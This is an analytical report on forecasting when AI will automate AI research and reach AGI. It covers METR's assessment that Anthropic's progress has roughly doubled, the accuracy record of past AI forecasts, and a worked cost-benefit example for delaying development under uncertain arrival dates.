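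The uplift calculation has the same form as before, but it uses uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Current uplift is the least certain of the three numbers. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. In an Anthropic staff survey from April, the average was 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

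With Kokotajlo's parameter estimates, all three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he guessed the parameters for all three. The group admits that its members may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already thought, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

Lifland's August forecast was also very uncertain, with 80% of the probability falling between June 2027 and October 2070. Yet in November, less than three months later, Lifland joined the others in expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. That was more than two years earlier than the August median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone. The main reason was a report from METR.

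### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

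The main evidence in the public report is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

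That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR reran the numbers under other assumptions, such as how hard the test questions are, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

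Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Unreleased internal models make that interpretation hard to defend, so people without access to them will tend to notice an acceleration late.

According to the summary of the report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

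Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is believable, and the report's conclusions are hardly flattering to a company that says it worries about faster AI development. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty.

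METR was also less reassured than Anthropic about the models of mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From twice the pace to 2027

When the pace of progress doubles, AI may account for only part of the increase. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7 to the original 1, which gives 1.7.

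The forecasters had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, between 1.15 and 1.3.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress also implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning for a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

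1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. AI's help goes mostly into the software. If only software speeds up, it has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (This range corresponds to software having supplied between a half and two-thirds of the earlier growth.) Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
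2. Better software takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is unchanged, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour each month. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore about 10 times.

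Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which is far more useful than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. The two figures are close, but Cotra's is based on METR's estimate, so an error in the size of the acceleration or in AI's share of it would carry over to Cotra's figure.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to turn the acceleration into a date:

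| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
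| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes software progress alone can feed an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. To get it, the group left the model and its parameter ranges unchanged and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's finding. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations had produced a speed-up that large by November, and the share was even smaller in the group's other versions. The median of such a small and unusual set depends heavily on the extreme parameter values that made those simulations match. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because that meant AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in a typical surviving simulation. The forecasters do not yet know why the model was wrong. They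 published quickly, warned readers of possible modelling errors, and said they thought such errors very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The straight-line method is harder to dismiss because it still gives 2027 while assuming only that AI's research taste keeps improving at the past year's pace, without further acceleration. It does require a judgement about how good AI's taste is now and how good it would have to be, much as choosing a required time horizon does.

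The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use Anthropic's data and several depend on the same recent acceleration. If that acceleration proves temporary, most of the dates will move together. Mowshowitz, who found METR's results unsurprising, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

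### How much of the acceleration is real, and will it last?

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them may be wrong, and this was a serious problem before November. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Forecasters can reply that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate. Their August estimate relied on staff answers rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and bias could produce that rise only if it was itself growing quickly.

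Counting code is a way to estimate productivity without asking anyone. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues from this that coding agents must have made researchers at least twice as productive overall. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That assumption is the most likely to fail, because AI can easily write long code.

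The November dates depend less on self-reports than they may appear to. The method that uses the reports most directly gives the latest date in the table. Distrusting the staff's reports can even bring forward the date from the method based on uplift per ECI point. That method gives December 2027 if the reports are accurate, but July if AI did no meaningful research work a year ago, because all of AI's help must then have appeared within twelve months.

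The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. AI is best at work that a computer can check automatically, and benchmarks consist largely of such work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's test. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's test. By the arithmetic above, with a 4-month doubling time, AI is about 17 months ahead of METR's trend on the easily checked tasks. On the internal tasks it is only four to six months behind, and that lag doesn't seem to be growing quickly. A forecaster who uses progress on easily checked tasks to predict when AI can do a researcher's job will name a date that is much too early.

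Research taste is hard to check, because it can take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress clearly accelerated from 2024 on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's estimate of a doubled pace has the same limit, since it covers well-specified tasks.

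Nearly all of the new evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist gives the best alternative explanation of its numbers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On nostalgebraist's reading, only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's models show no change of pace in 2024 and a similar doubling in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so perhaps they don't explain Anthropic's either, and Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if agents had added a second acceleration to the first.

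This fits the lower ratio of 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers, and METR's view that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration. METR's 80% is a claim about what sustains the pace now, and the evidence for it is in the redacted part of the report, so outsiders can't settle the question. If AI supplied only a quarter of the extra progress, its speed-up would be about 1.2, within the range Greenblatt expected. The case for the February 2027 date would then no longer hold, but the straight-line forecast would, because it depends on the recent pace continuing, whatever the cause.

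The next year of data should help to separate the two explanations. If a new training method produced a one-time gain, Anthropic's index would keep rising by about 29 points a year until the method stopped yielding improvements. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the index's rise should accelerate.

The last objection is that researchers can think faster without getting faster results. Cotra's square-root rule partly accounts for this, since ten times the software progress would take a hundred times the labour if the supply of computing power for experiments stayed fixed. The limit could be stricter. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. Better research taste would help, since good researchers run fewer useless experiments, but a company still has to train each new model before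 benefiting from a new method. Lifland and colleagues added this training delay to their model in August, which made very fast progress after an Automated Coder less likely. Halstead went further and allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the step from an Automated Coder to TED-AI to at least six months.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had its analysis of the possible bottlenecks redacted. Chips and experiments may well become the main constraint later, but they would have to do so within about a year to rule out a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

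## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters who extend trends and experts who answer surveys disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Neither group has a record of success on AGI itself, because nothing has yet arrived that people agree to call AGI. Predictions of AGI by 2000 were wrong, but a prediction of AGI in 2100 can't be proved wrong yet, however poor the reasoning behind it. Forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores and company revenue, can be checked within a year or two, so they are a much better guide to who forecasts well, though perhaps not to who is right about AGI.

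### Sixty years of dates for AGI

The usual evidence that experts cannot date AGI comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year: the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which they put the chance at 50% if they gave a probability, and the stated year if they described AI somewhat above or below human level. Armstrong and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions labelled as expert with the 33 labelled as non-expert.

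Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failures.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake, as both of them now agree. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The dataset recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not who was an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people,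 including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026 without the correction.

Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, with these results in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

| Who made the prediction | Share expecting AI in 10–25 years | Share expecting it after more than 75 years |
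|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups' forecasts do seem to differ. AGI researchers' forecasts are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, which suggests that interest in AGI influences forecasts at least as much as technical knowledge does. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. These differences don't show which group is most accurate, so the correction removes a reason to dismiss experts but doesn't show that their forecasts are reliable.

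The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction in every group except "others". One popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound important, but the researcher will have retired before the prediction can be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

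A forecast date that keeps receding isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year, their median date is 20 years away, and it will still be 20 years away in a decade if the discovery hasn't come. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes fairly predictably from work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Anyone who extrapolates the trend in time horizons to AGI is assuming that the remaining progress is grind.

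The median survey forecast was 2047 in 2023 and 2050 in 2026. Both dates were 24 years away at the time, which fits the old pattern suspiciously well. The AI Futures Project's dates do not fit it at all. With this much disagreement, many individual forecasts must be wrong, but, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out, the spread of forecasts as a whole can still be informative.

Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for doubt does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but people forecasting AGI may never find out and can practise only on smaller questions.

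### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many resolved questions, and there are now enough about AI to do it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely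 hard mathematics problems. By September it had scored 94%.

The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

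Todd attributes many of these errors to a change of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that is doubling deserves more attention than it usually gets.

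Calling the company leaders' forecasts "a little too fast" is generous. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. A year's delay hardly matters for a new coding tool, but if the error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, AGI promised in two years may be six years away. Todd's comparison also mixes formal forecasts with looser statements, and one unexpected acceleration can account for many of the misses.

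A more systematic test began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when 169 experts and superforecasters entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. On the questions about AI performance on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

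If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models helped with all four, so the forecasts were less badly calibrated than those numbers suggest. Over all 38 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

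But not all forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
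| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software issues (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one clear underestimate and one modest overestimate. Their worst errors were about revenue and public concern. They expected half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Todd's "almost everyone" needs qualifying, because people who already expected fast progress were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, and much of the surprise in mathematics came in 2026.

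### How AI 2027 was both too fast and one of the best forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario includes many numbers so that people can check it later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the actual pace of AI progress with the scenario's. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so progress on this measure was a third as fast as predicted. Averaging over many such measures, they put progress in February 2026 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

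They graded their own work but did not choose the most flattering method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. Some of the rise since February may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%.

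The scenario's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, and Epoch AI's respondents made the same mistake. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

AI progress has been slower than in this scenario but faster than most people expected. Suppose the scenario has AI reaching some level after 12 months, most forecasters expect it to take 24, and it actually takes 16. Progress would then be 75% as fast as in the scenario and 150% as fast as most forecasters expected.

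Kokotajlo and colleagues set AI 2027 in the year they thought most likely for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario should therefore turn out too fast more often than too slow, even if their probabilities were exactly right. A grade of 75% doesn't show that they forecast badly, but it should worry readers who took the title as a firm prediction.

The scenario was too slow in some respects. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

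### Should forecasters bring their AGI dates forward?

Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next revise a date. If they expect from experience that they will probably move it earlier, they should do so now. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and superforecasters have all been surprised by how fast AI has progressed, which is a good reason for them to expect AGI sooner than they otherwise would.

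The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The experts' median forecast was that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did. Their underestimates seem specific to AI. They also underestimated AI revenue, which companies can't raise by training models on the test, as they can with benchmark scores.

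If progress runs 1.5 times as fast as the LEAP experts assumed and nothing else changes, their 24 years to AGI become 16, and the date moves from 2050 to 2042. If it runs twice as fast, the date becomes 2038. To predict 2028, a forecaster needs a further argument, such as that AI will accelerate its own development or that less remains to be done than the experts thought.

The case against a large correction starts with that remaining distance. People can expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean less than they appear to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about what benchmark progress means, so high scores do not refute Erdil. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally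 well, with a slight and statistically insignificant advantage for the later group.

AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge how far it is from AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They cite a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. GPT-4 is now old, but any forecaster who averages many test scores into one number still faces this problem.

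Some scores also overstate ability, because test questions leak into the training data or companies tune their models to the test. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. FrontierMath raises a different concern, because OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its results.

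However, contamination cannot explain AI's results in mathematics in 2026. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. The answers could not have leaked beforehand because no one had found them yet. These solutions are probably the best evidence that the benchmark gains reflected real ability, at least in work that is easy to check.

The last argument for late dates is that AI has been deployed slowly. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, argued that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. However, revenue grew faster than either side expected. Slow deployment is also relevant mainly to forecasts of AGI's economic effects.

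On balance, the record justifies a sizeable correction to forecasts for skills that are easy to check. The correction for AGI should be smaller because, if AGI must also run factories or persuade cautious employers to use it, its progress may resemble that of green hydrogen more than progress on a mathematics test.

Kokotajlo is a strong candidate for the best forecasting record. In 2021 he published a scenario that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, along with many things that did not happen. But a good short-term record may not be a reason to defer to someone's long-term forecasts. The tournament's organisers hoped to find that accurate short-term forecasters shared a view of long-term risks, and the correlations were close to zero. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher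 Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasters with something to gain

Most prominent forecasters benefit from being believed. An AI company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars benefits if investors think AGI is near. An organisation founded to warn about AGI would struggle to hold attention if AGI were fifty years away, and a researcher whose methods compete with large language models may prefer to hear that those models are reaching their limits. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies could move prediction market prices to influence the public narrative. This is easiest on questions about the distant future, where few people trade.

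Social ties are harder to spot than financial ones. Forecasters and laboratory staff often know one another, so their errors can be correlated, as they could be among the summit attendees.

Forecasters' motives don't show whether they are right. Company leaders had the most obvious financial interest of anyone Todd scored, yet their forecasts over 18 months were more accurate than the superforecasters'. They may have benefited from seeing unreleased models. But results soon exposed any exaggeration in those forecasts, whereas a claim about AGI in 2032 can't be checked for years. Forecasters' interests therefore matter most when there is little track record to judge them by, as is now the case for AGI itself.

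### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the progress they predict. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip. The semiconductor industry then adopted it as a planning target, and companies spent what they needed to meet it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of AGI could work the same way if investors who expect it by 2030 pay for the data centres that make it possible by then. Sceptical forecasts could delay AGI by discouraging that spending.

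A forecast can also turn out wrong because people heeded it. If governments slow development because of a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will appear in 2027, and none appears until 2032, the forecast will look wrong even though it may have accurately described what would have happened without the slowdown. Lifland and colleagues did not make clear until August 2026 that their dates assume no such slowdown. If an intervention did slow development, nobody could score those dates.

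## How should an uncertain arrival date enter the decision?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about frontier AI development before anyone can check the long-range forecasts. An arrival date alone is little help, because AGI could be safe in 2030 or disastrous in 2050, depending on whether people have learned to control it by then. When the decision is whether to slow down, the date matters mainly because it affects the chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready.

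### A worked example

The following is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose adequate safeguards (the technical methods, security and laws that would make AGI acceptably safe) need five more years of work. Suppose also that AGI, for as long as it hasn't arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median wait is M years, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every M years, so:

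chance that AGI arrives within 5 years = 1 − 2^(−5/M)

Now add a policy. Call the harm to expect from AGI without safeguards H. Delay costs C, which includes postponed benefits and any ground lost to rivals, and it would cut the harm in half. It is then worth its cost when:

C ÷ H < ½ × chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards

| Median wait for AGI | Chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards | Delay is worthwhile if cost ÷ harm is below |
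|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69% | 0.34 |
| 10 years | 29% | 0.15 |
| 24 years | 13% | 0.07 |

All three forecasters should support delay if its downsides are 2% as large as the harm it could prevent, and oppose it if they are 40% as large. Their dates lead them to different decisions only when the ratio is between 7% and 34%. At 20%, for instance, only the forecaster with the 3-year median would delay. People can therefore argue about timelines for years without the answer changing what either side should do. To tell whether their disagreement affects the decision, they first have to estimate the downsides of delay and the harm it could prevent.

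The dates in the table change the threshold about fivefold, but estimates of the harm differ by much more. If one person thinks AGI without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks it has a 50% chance, their estimates of H differ fiftyfold, even if they agree about everything else.

The assumption that delay halves the harm matters as much as the date does. If delay would reduce the harm by only a tenth, the threshold for the forecaster with the 3-year median falls to 0.07, the same as for someone with a 24-year median who thinks delay would halve the harm. An arrival forecast doesn't include an estimate of how much delay would reduce the harm. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general: officials can't learn from a 20% forecast whether a given action would change the event's probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional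 questions instead, such as how a timeline would move under a particular policy.

The five years are also a guess. The table below varies them and keeps everything else the same.

| Time the safeguards need | Chance AGI comes first, 3-year median | 10-year median | 24-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 years | 69% | 29% | 13% |
| 20 years | 99% | 75% | 44% |
| 50 years | Almost 100% | 97% | 76% |

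If the safeguards take two years, the forecaster with the shortest timeline sees more than six times as much danger as the one with the longest, but if they take fifty, the difference is about a third. So people who think the safety problem is fairly easy have the most reason to care about the date.

The example also treats the two waiting times as unrelated. But better AI may help people build safeguards, which would make an early arrival less dangerous than the table implies. Or governments may do nothing until AGI looks close, in which case they would be no better prepared for a late arrival than for an early one. The harm from a delay may also depend on the date, because a delay that ends long before AGI was due may postpone very little.

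### The median can hide the part that matters

Assuming a constant yearly chance is crude, but it fits some forecasts. With a 24-year median, the formula gives an 11% chance of arrival within four years, close to the 10% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Other forecasts have quite different early tails. Forecasters A and B, the invented pair with the same median of 2036, gave AGI a 15% and a 38% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If the safeguards will be ready then, and delay again halves the harm, A should accept delay up to a cost ratio of 0.075 and B up to 0.19. At a ratio of 0.1, A should vote against delay and B should vote for it.

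The sensible deadline for preparing for AGI depends on how bad the possible outcomes would be, which the calculation above already takes into account. Some campaigners for a pause say planners should use the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. That is better than using the median year, since a government that finishes its preparations then has a 50% chance of being late. But the 10% threshold is also arbitrary. People accept a 10% chance of rain on a picnic but wouldn't board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

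A loose definition of AGI is also most misleading in the early tail of a forecast. Metaculus has an easier AGI question that asks for a single system able to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all of this without endangering anyone. Anyone who treats the 10% date from that question as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe also needs to argue that the same system could automate AI research.

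### Preparing too early and preparing too late

Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing for AGI too late and too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may respond chaotically, and better-organised countries may pull ahead. Everyone will also see who failed. If governments prepare in the 2020s and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway. On this account, preparing too early is clearly the smaller mistake.

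The harm done by restrictions is harder to see. Compliance rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Barriers to open-source models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly drafted limits could stop people using current AI for defence. Some researchers will drop projects, and nobody can count the inventions that would have resulted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from asymmetry has no natural limit, since a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any spending to prevent it.

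These two accounts are mostly about different policies. Hiring people who can test AI models costs almost nothing compared with the harm it might prevent, so the cost falls below the threshold for all three forecasters. The worries about incumbents and abandoned research apply to restrictions, which cost much more. The asymmetry therefore strongly supports building capacity but gives much weaker support for restricting development, which needs its own comparison of cost and harm.

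Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line between measures that make sense on any timeline and measures that depend on one:

| Suits any timeline | Depends on a timeline |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise inside government | Strict safety requirements in the near term, which assume AGI is close |
| The capacity to evaluate AI systems and track their progress | Waiting to see before helping workers adjust, which assumes AGI is distant |
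| Forums for international coordination | |
| Safety research in companies and better measurement by research funders | |

The measures in the left-hand column depend on dates more than they seem to. If the median arrival date is three years away, a testing institute that takes five years to become competent has a 69% chance of not being ready when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues propose measures that nobody will regret, but they admit that many would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so the measures may not be enough.

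Some items in the right-hand column can't wait for evidence either. They would use labour-market conditions to decide when to expand support for displaced workers, but they note that unemployment insurance, retraining places and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A government can safely wait for a signal only if it can respond faster than the problem grows. They don't think governments can respond that fast to dangerous capabilities, and they advise governments to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

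### Precaution, irreversibility and the value of waiting

That advice is a form of precaution. According to the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Applied to AGI, the principle means that the common excuse of waiting for experts to agree on a date doesn't justify inaction. They may never agree, and their disagreement doesn't make the early dates unlikely.

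The main objection to the precautionary principle is that action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed this objection against strong versions of the principle. It fits the AI debate unusually well, because precautionary reasoning is also used to argue for continuing. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause because China would not join it, and adds that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears Chinese dominance can each treat one outcome as outweighing all others, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. They have to compare how likely each outcome is and how much each policy would change it.

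Defenders can narrow the principle to outcomes that nobody can undo, such as extinction, whereas countries that fall behind sometimes catch up. This strengthens the defenders' case, though Bessent's side can reply that a government with a monopoly on advanced AI might also be impossible to remove.

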